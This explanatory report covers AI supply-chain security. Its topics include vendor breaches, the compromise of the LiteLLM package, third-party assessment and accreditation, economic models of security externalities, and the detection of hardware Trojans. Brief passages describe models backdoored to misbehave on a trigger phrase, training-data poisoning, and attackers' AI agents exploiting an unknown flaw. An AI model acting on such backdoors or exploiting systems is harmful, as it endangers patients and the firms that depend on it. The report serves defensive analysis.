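# Independent assessment of AI supply-chain risk and the pricing of insecurity

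## The AI supply chain and the bodies that assess it

One firm designs the chips for an artificial intelligence (AI) system, another manufactures them, and others build the servers, run the data centres, collect training data, train the model, write the software packages around it and sell the finished application. These firms and their components make up the AI supply chain. A security failure at one firm can harm people who have no contract with it. In an independent assessment of this risk, an outside body examines a supplier or its product and reports how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Pricing the insecurity means charging the supplier according to that assessment, for instance through its insurance premium.

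Other industries have long traced and certified what goes into their products. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) compares AI to processed food. A batch number lets a manufacturer trace a contaminated ingredient to its supplier, who can then warn every other manufacturer that bought from the same batch. Independently certified labels such as "nut-free facility" let shoppers decide without studying the factory. Sheh and Geappen write that equivalent tracing for AI is still under development, and that end-users tend to carry the most risk while knowing the least about it.

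### From a hospital back to a foundry

A hospital might buy an AI assistant that listens to consultations and writes a summary for the patient's record. The firm that sells the assistant, the application firm, stores material from many hospitals, which an intruder could steal or change. The application firm might notice the intrusion in its logs, and the hospital would normally learn of it from the firm.

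News of a breach at an AI vendor can take months to reach the patients affected. Xsolis sells AI-powered software that helps hospitals review whether treatment is necessary and whether insurers will pay for it. Xsolis (2026) dates a phishing attack on its systems to 20 January 2026 and its discovery of the intrusion to 22 January. Mayo Clinic, one of its customers, learned of the incident on 23 April, and the public notice followed on 5 June. Patients then received a letter, Xsolis' *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which begins by explaining that their healthcare provider used a vendor of that name. TechTarget's *Healthcare AI platform Xsolis suffers data breach impacting 1.4M individuals* lists Social Security numbers and treatment information among the stolen data. More than 600 hospitals and other organizations use the platform, according to TechRepublic's *Healthcare Vendor Xsolis Reports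 Breach Affecting 1.4M People*, though the attack did not reach all of them. Phishing is an ordinary crime in which a deceptive message tricks someone into handing over access. Nothing in the public account points to a fault in the AI, so testing only the model would not have revealed the weakness that exposed these patients' data.

Software packages, bundles of ready-made code that developers download from public registries, are one step further back in the supply chain. The hospital's assistant probably uses a gateway, a package that gives an application one connection to many models. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that a compromised gateway library can put malicious code in the path of every request. This happened to LiteLLM, a popular gateway, on 24 March 2026, when attackers published two versions that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. The *Incident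 Report* (2026) from PyPI, the registry that hosted the package, traces the attack to an access token that leaked through an exploited dependency on Trivy, a tool developers use to find security holes.

FutureSearch, an outside party, found the malware because a bug in it crashed one of FutureSearch's machines, where a code editor plugin had installed LiteLLM. Without that bug, the malware might have run much longer. Accounts differ on how long the exposure lasted. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, put it at about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates*, while an alert from NHS Digital gives a window of almost three hours. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a count of victims in its title, but the summary is machine-written and the figure needs a better source. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues reported in *Contained* (2026) that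 attackers got into LiteLLM's release pipeline again on 21 October.

Chance also helped expose an attack on medical software. Attackers' AI agents found a previously unknown flaw in an open-source medical-imaging application at East Asian universities, and Amazon learned of the operation because the attackers had left one of their own servers unprotected, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026). The campaign began on 8 September, and the application's developers released a corrected version on 22 November, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026).

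The model developer is further up the supply chain than the packages. An intruder there could steal the model, or alter it so that it misbehaves when a particular phrase appears in a consultation. The developer has the best chance of noticing, since the application firm usually sees only the model's answers. Model developers also publish ordinary software, which has the usual weaknesses. In May 2026 attackers released a malicious version of the package that customers use to connect to the models of Mistral AI, a French developer. LiteLLM's *Security Update* credits the discovery to Aikido Security, an outside security company.

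The model developer in turn depends on data suppliers. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) lists model poisoning and data manipulation among the attacks that AI adds to the older problems of software. Poisoning means planting material in the training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. It is hard to notice because, as Sheh and Geappen explain, whoever stores the data may not know that it has become part of a dataset, and so has no reason to warn the model developer about tampering. The first sign could be a summary that misstates a test result. A doctor who caught the mistake would most likely blame the model's general unreliability, so nobody would look for an attacker.

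The assistant runs on a cloud provider's machines. A dishonest employee there, or another customer who broke out of their part of the machine, could read patient data while the model processes it. Only the provider's own monitoring is likely to catch this. The server maker installs firmware, the low-level code that starts a machine before its operating system loads, and malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of all the software above it. A chip designer could leave a flaw in the circuits that separate one customer's memory from another's. The foundry, which manufactures the chip, could in principle alter its circuits.

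The hospital cannot see any of this, but a large chip buyer can see some of it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) directs organizations to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them. The tester checks that the host computer cannot read the chip's protected memory and that the chip rejects firmware without a valid signature. The tester also checks the chip's attestation, the signed statement the chip issues about the software it is running. These tests can show that the security features work on the sampled chips, but they would probably miss a circuit that someone at the foundry had designed to stay dormant until a rare signal arrived.

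### Three layers, and a risk to set aside

These suppliers can be sorted into three layers. The hardware layer contains the foundry, the chip designer, the server maker and the cloud provider's data centres. The model layer contains the model developer and the data suppliers. The software and deployment layer contains the packages, the application and the way the hospital sets it up. Sheh and Geappen instead use four components (data, models, programs and infrastructure) and stress that one firm may play several roles. The boundaries are loose in any scheme. For example, a cloud provider owns buildings and also rents out software.

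Dividing the AI supply chain into layers helps organize the work, but treating the layers as separate risks is dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, so a rigorous test of one part can still support a wrong conclusion about the whole. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, made the same point, locating the vulnerability in the AI system rather than the model.

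Security risk here means the risk that someone, including an AI system acting beyond its authorization, gains access, takes data or changes a system's behaviour without permission. Supply interruption is a separate risk. Sheh and Geappen cite earlier work on the industry's dependence on Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, and on Nvidia's own dependence on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. If TSMC's factories stopped, the hospital might wait a long time for computing capacity, but nobody would have broken into anything. Surveys often combine the two risks. TechTarget reports that a survey by Omega Systems, which sells security services, found that about 85% of 200 healthcare executives and IT leaders had seen a vendor disrupt their operations in the past year. That figure does not separate outages from intrusions. The discussion below leaves out interruption but still covers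 dependence on a few suppliers, because one compromised component can cause losses at many firms at once.

### Who examines whom

In a first-party assessment, a firm examines its own product, as a model developer does when it tests a model before release. In a second-party assessment, the customer examines the supplier. In a third-party assessment, a body that is neither the supplier nor the customer does the examining. The terms cause some confusion because hospitals also call their vendors "third parties". The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) is a manual for hospitals vetting AI vendors, with fifteen pages of questions to ask them, so it covers second-party assessment despite its title.

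According to the same guide, that work is hard because hospitals keep incomplete lists of their vendors, see little of the subcontractors and open-source parts behind them, and have trouble verifying what vendors say about their own security. Geller (2026), in *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools*, also describes security teams too short-staffed to monitor the technology their organizations are adopting. More staff would solve only part of the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives reasons why even a diligent user may be unaware of a risk. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and a supplier may not realize that it has created a risk. Some risks arise only when one firm's component interacts with another's, so outside assessors would also miss them if they examined either firm alone.

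A third-party assessor can have much better access to a vendor than a customer does. Six hundred hospitals could each send a vendor a questionnaire and still learn less than one assessor who had read its logs and interviewed its engineers. Brundage and colleagues base their case for outside assessment on this advantage. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that assess themselves.

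But then the hospital has to trust the assessor. Credentials are meant to supply that trust, and they come in rising degrees of formality:

- Registration puts a name on an official list. The keeper of the list may check little more than who the applicant is.
- Certification is a third party's statement that a product, system or organization meets a standard. It usually concerns the supplier, although some bodies also certify individual auditors.
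- Accreditation is an authority's finding that an assessor is competent and impartial for a stated scope of work.
- A licence is legal permission. Without it, doing the work is unlawful.

Certification and accreditation are easy to mix up. In Britain, the government appoints the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) as the national accreditation body. UKAS accredits BSI, a standards and certification company, to certify others against ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. BSI can then certify the firm that makes the hospital's assistant. The hospital sees a certificate from BSI, and the UKAS accreditation gives it reason to believe that BSI was competent to issue one. The certificate covers less than buyers tend to assume. It attests that the firm has a working system for managing security risks within a defined part of its business, not that nobody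 can break into the assistant.

Financial auditing uses the other two credentials. An American accountant holds a licence from a state board, and a firm that audits listed companies must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects registered firms and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar system for the most advanced AI developers, with an accreditation programme for auditors and, above it, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

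### From a finding to a price

A security externality is the expected loss that a firm's insecurity causes others and that the firm does not pay for. For example, a resident who props open the street door of an apartment block avoids carrying a key, but his neighbours bear most of the extra risk of burglary.

Xsolis offered patients a year of free identity monitoring. The company does not cover the time patients spend freezing their credit, or any losses from fraud that follows, unless a contract or a court requires it to. Xsolis reports no evidence that anyone has misused the data, so the final loss may be small. But the externality is an expected loss, which exists before anyone knows how a particular breach turns out. Contracts can make the externality larger. The Health Sector Coordinating Council complains of vendors that use one-sided terms to shift risk onto hospitals.

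The proposed remedy has four steps: assessing suppliers, scoring the risk, pricing it, and checking the assessors. Each step depends on the one before it and can fail in its own way. The idea of pricing supply-chain insecurity predates its application to AI. In *A Market-Oriented Approach to Supply Chain Security*, Norris, Rodgers and colleagues set out to quantify and eventually price the security risk in supply chains, with defence purchasing in mind.

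Assessment works only if the assessor examines what the customer receives. FutureSearch found that one of the malicious LiteLLM versions had no counterpart in the project's public source code, because the attackers had apparently uploaded it straight to the registry. Even a careful reviewer of the source code would have found nothing wrong. Findings also go out of date, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that in some respects this happens within days or weeks. Two competent assessors who examine the same supplier also need to reach roughly the same finding, or a score based on their work will partly depend on which assessor the supplier hired.

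Scoring turns the findings from all three layers into an estimate of how likely a loss is and how large it would be. The score is useful for pricing only if suppliers with bad scores actually cause greater losses than suppliers with good ones. It also has to account for shared components, because ten hospital applications that rely on the same gateway can all fail at once, and scoring each application separately would not reveal that risk.

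An insurer, a large customer, a regulator or some other body such as a court must then have the power to charge the price, and the charge has to reach the firm that can fix the weakness. This is difficult for much of the software in the hospital's assistant, which is free and whose maintainers may have no insurance premiums to raise or sales to lose. Another respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* doubted that the present software market holds even commercial vendors responsible for vulnerabilities in their own products.

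Once an assessor's finding has financial consequences, suppliers have a motive to look for a lenient assessor, and assessors who want the next contract have a motive to be lenient. The fourth link is therefore an authority that can withdraw accreditation. To do so fairly, it must distinguish careless assessors from unlucky ones. A single breach at a certified firm is little evidence either way, so the authority would need records of what later happened to many of the firms each assessor passed. The score requires the same loss records.

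## Why suppliers do not pay for the insecurity they pass on

A hypothetical supplier sells an AI application to 1,000 hospitals. Each year it has a 5% chance of a serious breach, which would cost the supplier $10 million and each hospital $500,000. A security control costing $2 million a year would cut that chance to 2%. On average, the control would save the supplier 3% of $10 million, or $300,000 a year, so a manager who looks only at the company's own accounts will turn it down. But it would also save the hospitals 3% of $500 million, or $15 million a year. The total saving would be $15.3 million a year, compared with the control's cost of $2 million.

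A charge equal to the hospitals' expected losses would lead the supplier to buy the control. The supplier would pay $25 million a year without the control and $10 million with it, a saving far larger than the control's cost. The charge has to depend on what the supplier does, because a flat levy of $25 million on every supplier of this size would not change the supplier's decision. The supplier would buy the control even if the charge covered only a little over 11% of the hospitals' losses, which leaves a lot of room for error in an assessor's estimates.

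### Customers who cannot tell the difference

In this example, the control is worth $15,000 a year to each hospital, and each hospital's share of the cost is only $2,000. The supplier could add $5,000 to its price, buy the control, and leave everyone better off. It doesn't, because a hospital can't see whether the supplier bought the control.

The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, the average gets worse, and the price falls again. The security economists Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore applied the argument to software in 2006. Any vendor can claim that its product is secure, and buyers who can't check the claim won't pay extra for it, so a vendor that spends money on security loses out to one that doesn't.

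Suppose half of the suppliers that claim to have the control actually have it. A hospital would then pay up to $7,500 extra for the claim. But a supplier can quietly drop the control, keep making the claim, and save $2,000 per customer. As more suppliers do this, hospitals pay less for the claim, until they pay nothing and no supplier has the control. Hospitals are slow to learn from experience which suppliers have the control. Over five years, a supplier with it has a 90% chance of no breach and a supplier without it has a 77% chance, so a clean record is only weak evidence that a supplier has the control. A trustworthy assessor could tell them apart much sooner.

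### How much security is worth buying

Real firms choose how much to spend on security as well as whether to spend. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of this choice in 2002. Let v be the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing more, L the loss from a breach, and S(z) the probability of a breach if the firm spends z more. The firm chooses z to maximize (v − S(z))L − z. It therefore spends until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

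Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of curves S, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. An exponential curve shows where this number comes from. If S(z) = v·e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is, the best level of spending is z = ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. That share is largest when x = e, where it equals 1/e.

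In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended their model to include losses that fall on others. Counting those losses raises the best level of security spending by at most 37% of their expected value. The invented supplier expects to lose $500,000 a year itself, so the same percentage limits what it should spend for its own sake to about $184,000. The hospitals expect to lose $25 million, which raises the limit by $9.2 million. The $2 million control therefore costs far more than the supplier should spend for its own sake, but far less than the limit that includes the hospitals' losses.

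The 37% figure is a ceiling, and firms shouldn't treat it as a budget. It also depends on how risk falls as spending rises. For example, a control that eliminates a risk for a fixed price is worth buying at anything up to the full expected loss.

### When one firm's security depends on another's

Firms often expose each other to risk, unlike the hospitals discussed so far, which have only been victims. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) starts with the example of airline baggage. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but it also carries bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that had travelled from Malta to London through Frankfurt, and nobody inspected it at Frankfurt or Heathrow.

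Their model has two identical firms, each of which can adopt a security control at cost c. Without the control, a firm suffers a direct loss of L with probability p and passes a loss of L to the other firm with probability q. The control removes a firm's direct risk but does not protect it from losses passed on by the other firm. A firm can lose L only once.

Let p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = $100 million and c = $9 million. The table gives each firm's expected cost in millions of dollars, with the first firm's cost first.

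| | Second firm invests | Second firm does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| First firm invests | 9, 9 | 29, 10 |
| First firm does not invest | 10, 29 | 28, 28 |

A firm that invests alone pays $9 million for the control and still expects to lose qL, or $20 million, through its neighbour. If neither invests, each expects to lose $10 million directly. The $20 million expected loss through its neighbour then applies only in the 90% of cases where the firm hasn't already suffered the loss, so it adds $18 million, for a total of $28 million.

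If the second firm invests, the first firm compares c with pL. The control costs $9 million and prevents $10 million of expected loss, so the first firm invests. If the second firm doesn't invest, the first compares c + qL with pL + (1 − p)qL, so it invests only when c is below pL(1 − q). That threshold is $8 million, so it doesn't invest. The control is worth less when the second firm doesn't invest because some of the losses it would have prevented happen anyway.

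Both outcomes are therefore stable, because neither firm can gain by changing its decision alone. Together the two firms pay $18 million if both invest and $56 million if neither does, yet they can remain at $56 million without either making a mistake.

A small fine can be enough to get both firms to invest, because if one invests, the other will follow willingly. Kunreuther and Heal's formula puts the smallest effective fine at just over $1 million here, the gap between the control's price and the $8 million threshold, even though an unprotected firm exposes its neighbour to a $20 million expected loss. When firms differ, investment by a few may lead the rest to invest, and *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for this kind of tipping. But if the control costs more than $10 million, no firm invests voluntarily, whatever its neighbour does, so persuading one firm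 doesn't bring along the other.

The problem is worse in computer networks than among airlines because one infected machine can infect all the others. A popular package like LiteLLM can similarly carry malware to everyone who installs it. In Kunreuther and Heal's network version, q can't exceed p, since a computer must catch a virus before it can pass it on. With both at 0.1, a firm will pay up to $9 million for the control if it has one unprotected neighbour, about $3.5 million if it has ten, and only about $52,000 if it has fifty. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) bases its own underinvestment theorem on the same mechanism.

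Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* looks at how people's efforts combine to make a system reliable. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, people are tempted to leave the work to whoever cares most. In the weakest-link case, reliability depends on the smallest effort, just as a wall is only as high as its lowest section, so extra effort by anyone else is wasted.

For example, suppose an application firm would lose $100 million if its product failed, and the maintainer of a package inside it would lose $2 million. Let the chance of failure be e^(−x), where x is the smaller of the two firms' efforts, and let each unit of effort cost $1 million. The maintainer stops when the chance of failure reaches 50%, because more effort would cost it more than it saves. The application firm would like 1%, but it can't achieve that by working harder on its own code. If the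 two firms acted as one, they would continue until the chance of failure was about 2%. The application firm's best option is to pay for the maintainer's security, provided it knows which package is the weakest link.

### What NotPetya cost the customers

These models use invented numbers. The best measurement of how losses actually spread comes from NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017 to damage Ukrainian organizations. It entered through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used for tax reporting, and spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. NotPetya also showed why one machine's security depends on another's. Microsoft had already released a patch for one of the flaws it used, but the malware could enter patched computers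 with passwords stolen from unpatched ones.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) studies the customers of firms hit by the NotPetya cyberattack. It identifies eight listed companies with direct damage, including Maersk, FedEx and the drugmaker Merck, and finds 233 of their customers in a database of supply relationships. Using data from 2014 to 2018, it compares the change in these customers' profits with the change at unaffected firms in the same country, industry and size group. This difference-in-differences design assumes that the two groups' profits would have moved together without the attack, and they had followed similar trends before it.

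The customers' operating profits fell by 1.3 percentage points of assets relative to the comparison firms, about a quarter of the median firm's profitability. Crosignani and colleagues estimate the lost profits at $7.3 billion, about four times the $1.8 billion of reported costs at the eight companies. That ratio is rough because the standard error on the drop in profits is 0.6 points, nearly half the estimate. The losses came from halted deliveries and services rather than from malware reaching the customers, but they still count as a security externality because an intrusion caused them.

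The damage depended on whether a customer could buy from another supplier. Customers with one to four suppliers in the same industry as the supplier that was hit saw profits fall by 2.9 points, while those with five or more saw no measurable loss. The affected customers ran down their cash and borrowed more, at higher interest rates, but they didn't cut jobs or investment.

Four to one is a large ratio, but it is much smaller than the fifty to one in the hospital example. If the supplier's breach cost the hospitals $40 million in total instead of $500 million, the control would save everyone combined only $1.5 million a year, so even a regulator who counted every loss wouldn't think it worth $2 million. At these prices, the customers' losses have to be nearly six times the supplier's before the control is worth buying. An externality alone therefore doesn't show that a particular supplier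 should spend more, and someone has to estimate the losses to find out.

For an AI supplier, however, the maker of M.E.Doc may be a better comparison than Maersk, because it supplied the compromised software. The firm is Ukrainian, and Crosignani and colleagues left Ukrainian firms out of their sample. The eight companies and their customers together lost about $9 billion through that one program, more than a small software firm could ever have paid.

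### Rules for developers and the firms that build on them

An AI developer and the firms that build on its model share the work of making the final product safe, so each can leave that work to the other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game. A developer first raises the AI model to some level of safety, and an application firm then decides how much further to raise it. The two sides agree in advance how to split the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. Each side's cost rises with the square of its own effort. Safety is a single number in the game, so it can also stand for security.

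In their main example, the unregulated product reaches a safety level of 0.5. A regulator then requires the application firm, but not the developer, to reach 0.49. A floor below the existing level ought to do nothing, but it makes the product slightly less safe. If the two firms split the revenue evenly, their equations give these results:

| Rule | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Application firm's profit |
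|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Application firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and application firm 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Under the weak floor, the developer does no safety work and keeps its share of the revenue, because it knows that the application firm must make up any shortfall. The application firm does all the safety work for almost no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both sides a share, some weak floor has this effect. A floor at or above the unregulated level can't backfire in this way.

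The last row may be more important. Floors on both firms double the level of safety and raise both firms' profits. The firms couldn't achieve this just by promising each other to do more. The application firm moves last and would earn more by breaking its promise, so the promise is credible only with the rule.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer and several competing application firms, and finds that a minimum safety standard for either the developer or the application firms never lowers total investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler cost curve and to their leaving out competition and detailed bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Tsoy's game, the firms negotiate the developer's fee after it has done its safety work, so a developer that does less cannot charge as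 much, whereas in the earlier game the split is already fixed by then.

Tsoy finds another reason for developers to do too little safety work. Safety work on the model helps every application firm at once, so as a group the firms may be willing to pay for more of it. But each firm negotiates its fee separately, and the developer doesn't collect the full value of what it provides. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the application firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

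Neither model has been fitted to data from real AI companies, and Tsoy's covers everyday errors such as bad advice but not catastrophic risks. I would not choose a regulation based on either model.

They do suggest checking whether a low standard for firms that deploy AI gives its developers an excuse to do less.

### Could large buyers solve this by contract?

A large customer may not need a regulator. It can write security requirements into its contract, send in its own inspectors, and leave if the supplier doesn't meet the requirements. In the hospital example, the control costs the supplier $1.7 million a year more than it saves the supplier. A single hospital chain that stood to lose more than about $57 million in a breach would gain by paying the whole difference, and every smaller customer would be protected for free.

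The NotPetya study gives this argument some support. Within six months of the attack, affected customers had formed 13% to 15% more new relationships with alternative suppliers than comparable firms. By the following year they were also more likely to have dropped the suppliers that were hit. Those suppliers' share prices fell by about 5% when they disclosed the damage. So suppliers do pay something for the harm they pass on, even where no law makes them. Buyers can also act together. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and to refuse bags transferred from airlines that don't.

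But much of this discipline came after the damage. To act beforehand, a buyer has to know what the supplier is doing, and the lemons problem makes that difficult. The buyer also needs to be large. A hospital that would gain $15,000 from the control has little reason to spend $50,000 on lawyers and inspectors to get it, and would rather let another hospital do so. Even a large buyer may negotiate a separate, better-protected copy of the service for itself, which leaves the other 999 customers no safer.

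Contracts are weakest against suppliers several tiers away. The hospital has a contract only with the application firm. It can ask that firm to pass its requirements up the chain, but each firm has to enforce them on the next, and the hospital sees less at every step.

Even a buyer as powerful as the United States military has struggled to tell whether the parts it buys are genuine. Norris and colleagues cite a Senate inquiry that found 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronic parts in the defence supply chain in 2009 and 2010, involving over a million parts. Investigators had to trace parts back through the chain to learn their origin, and they did this for only 100 of the cases. In one case, counterfeit parts cost the Missile Defense Agency and its contractors $4.5 million in repairs. A buyer that can't tell whether a part is genuine is also unlikely to know how well the part's maker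 protects its own systems, although counterfeiting and poor security are different problems.

Crosignani and colleagues looked for losses among the customers of the affected customers and found none, apparently because the firms in between absorbed the shock with their cash and credit. This is some reason to worry less about how late deliveries affect distant tiers. But a firm that doesn't notice malicious code will pass it on intact, and the application firm's cash reserve does nothing to stop a tampered package from reaching the hospital.

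Contracts also leave out the patients. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a contract can divide a loss between the provider of an AI system and the firm that deploys it, but it doesn't allocate anything to the person harmed. If the hospital and its supplier agree that neither will pay for a patient's stolen identity, the patient still bears the loss.

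## Assessing chips, firmware and data centres

Chips are hard to assess even with full access to the supplier. Nvidia's Blackwell, a leading AI chip, has about 208 billion transistors, and changing a few dozen might be enough to undo its security. Engineers call such a deliberate change to a chip's circuits a hardware Trojan, and no software update can remove it.

### From the design to the foundry

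Most companies that design chips don't own a factory. They send a foundry a layout file, which gives the position of every transistor and wire, and the foundry turns it into masks, the stencils that print the circuit onto silicon. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that one person acting alone, with access to the file in transit or at the foundry, could tamper with the chip by swapping a few parts. Normal production would then print the change onto every chip.

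An assessor can begin by reading the designer's code for the circuit and checking that the layout matches it. This is the best chance of catching a dishonest designer, a corrupted design tool or a bad circuit block from another firm. Inspections of the finished chip usually compare it with the layout, so they depend on the layout being correct.

At the foundry, the assessor can find out who can open the layout files and how staff store and move the masks. The assessor can also check that the file wasn't changed on its way from the designer by comparing the two copies' hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file is altered. But foundries legitimately adjust layouts before making masks, for instance to correct for the way light blurs small shapes, and after that the hashes no longer match. From then on the assessor relies mostly on change logs and interviews. The American government has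 a Trusted Foundry programme for sensitive chips, but the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that private companies can use it only when they are contracting for the government.

### Looking inside a finished chip

The cheapest way to test a finished chip is to feed it inputs and check its outputs. A factory can test every chip this way without damaging them, but will find only the Trojans that those inputs happen to trigger. If a Trojan is triggered by one particular 64-bit number, a tester checking a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

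Side-channel tests look for dormant Trojans. They measure a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions, which extra circuits may change slightly, and compare the measurements with those of a "golden" chip known to be clean. Finding a golden chip is difficult. If someone altered the masks, every chip made from them has the same Trojan, so comparing the chips won't reveal it. Designers can also build detectors into the chip, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) warns that a dishonest foundry could alter the detector too.

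The most direct method is to strip the chip layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. This destroys the chip. X-ray imaging can leave it intact, but Dorschel and colleagues explain that it currently needs a particle accelerator as the source, and that infrared imaging can't show enough detail.

A German and Belgian team tested the microscope method in 2023 on four chips they already had. They couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so they made small changes to the layouts and checked whether colleagues could find the mismatches. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the colleagues found 37 of 40, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers assemble into a chip. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features,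 at 28 nanometres. The team hoped a cleaner room and a better microscope would fix this.

Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same images and found that five pairs of cells with different functions in the 28 nm standard-cell set had the same pattern of visible contacts, so sharper images of the same kind may not tell them apart. Typically, one cell in a pair passes a signal on and the other reverses it. To see what an attacker could do with such pairs, the team swapped two cells in a 28 nm layout of a small open-source processor and three in a 65 nm layout. Both altered designs treated every program as having the highest privilege level, which would let any program read secrets such as encryption keys. The team changed only the layout files and did not manufacture the chips.

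The evidence doesn't rule out using microscopes to check leading AI chips, even though these use much finer printing than 28 nm. The study covers only one set of cells at each size, and the finer 40 nm set had fewer close look-alikes than the 65 nm set. More expensive microscope techniques might also tell some of the pairs apart. Designers can avoid look-alike cells, and Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have little effect on chip area or speed. An assessor could check the design files for such cells without destroying any chips.

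### How many chips to test

If a fraction f of the devices has been tampered with, the chance that a random sample of n contains no tampered devices is (1 − f)^n. An assessor who wants a 95% chance of catching at least one needs that chance to be 0.05 or less. If one device in 1,000 has been tampered with and the test never misses, the assessor needs to sample 2,995 devices. Three divided by f is a good approximation of the required sample size.

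If one chip in 1,000 has been tampered with, an assessor must test about 3,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the test destroys the chip and each chip costs $30,000, that sample costs about $90 million. Even in a shipment of only 10,000 chips, ten of them bad, the assessor would have to destroy about 2,600. A test that misses half of the tampered chips doubles the number needed, and no sample is large enough for a test that can't detect the change at all. The *SL5 Standard* doesn't say how many AI chips its acceptance tests should cover. At the same rate of tampering, a sample of 100 would have less than a 10% chance of finding any.

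These calculations assume that the tampered devices are scattered at random, but a serious attacker has no reason to scatter them. A spy agency that wants one developer's model might intercept a single server on its way to that developer. If that server is one of 100,000 shipped by the maker, a random sample of 2,995 has a 3% chance of including it. The agency could also wait until after the acceptance tests to tamper with the server.

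The number of devices an assessor needs to test depends on where the tampering might have happened. A change to the masks affects every chip made from them, so destructively examining one chip is enough if the change is visible under the microscope. Interception may affect only one machine, so the assessor needs a cheap check that can be run on every machine without damaging it, such as comparing its firmware with an approved copy.

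Custody records list who held each device and when, along with the numbers on its security seals, which helps an assessor decide which machines to inspect closely. If nobody can account for four days that a server spent in a warehouse, the assessor can open that server instead of picking one at random. A complete record does not rule out tampering, since the person who tampered with the server may also have signed the form. The *SL5 Standard* therefore adds physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and at intervals afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

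### Reviewing firmware

Firmware is easier to assess because an expert can read its source code. Large data-centre operators used to commission their own reviews, but Microsoft says each review gave assurance only to the operator that commissioned it. Microsoft and Google joined with the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, to set up a common scheme called S.A.F.E. OCP's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) explains how the scheme works.

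The device maker chooses a reviewer from an approved list, and they agree on what the review will cover. The reviewer studies the threat model, a document that says what the device should protect and from whom, and writes one if it doesn't exist. The review itself can go to three depths:

- Scope 1 covers the source code and the overall design, including hard-coded passwords and ways around secure boot, the check that stops unauthorized firmware from loading.
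- Scope 2 covers the boundaries between components that don't fully trust each other.
- Scope 3 covers physical attacks, such as disturbing the power supply so that a chip skips a security check.

Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) give examples from their own reviews in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*. On one device, the boundary between the main system and a new protected area was so unclear that either could have attacked the other. In a physical test of another device, they quickly showed that an attacker could plausibly bypass secure boot.

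After the review, the maker fixes what it can and the reviewer tests the fixes. The reviewer then signs a short public report that lists the remaining vulnerabilities and gives the firmware's hash. The detailed report normally stays private.

OCP's technical advisory committee approves the reviewers, giving most weight to samples of their past reports. New reviewers are on probation for a year, after which each approval lasts one to three years. The committee can withdraw approval at any time, for example if a reviewer endorses firmware with passwords written into the code or loses control of its signing key. A reviewer can't belong to a company it reviews or have ties to a firm that sells attack methods.

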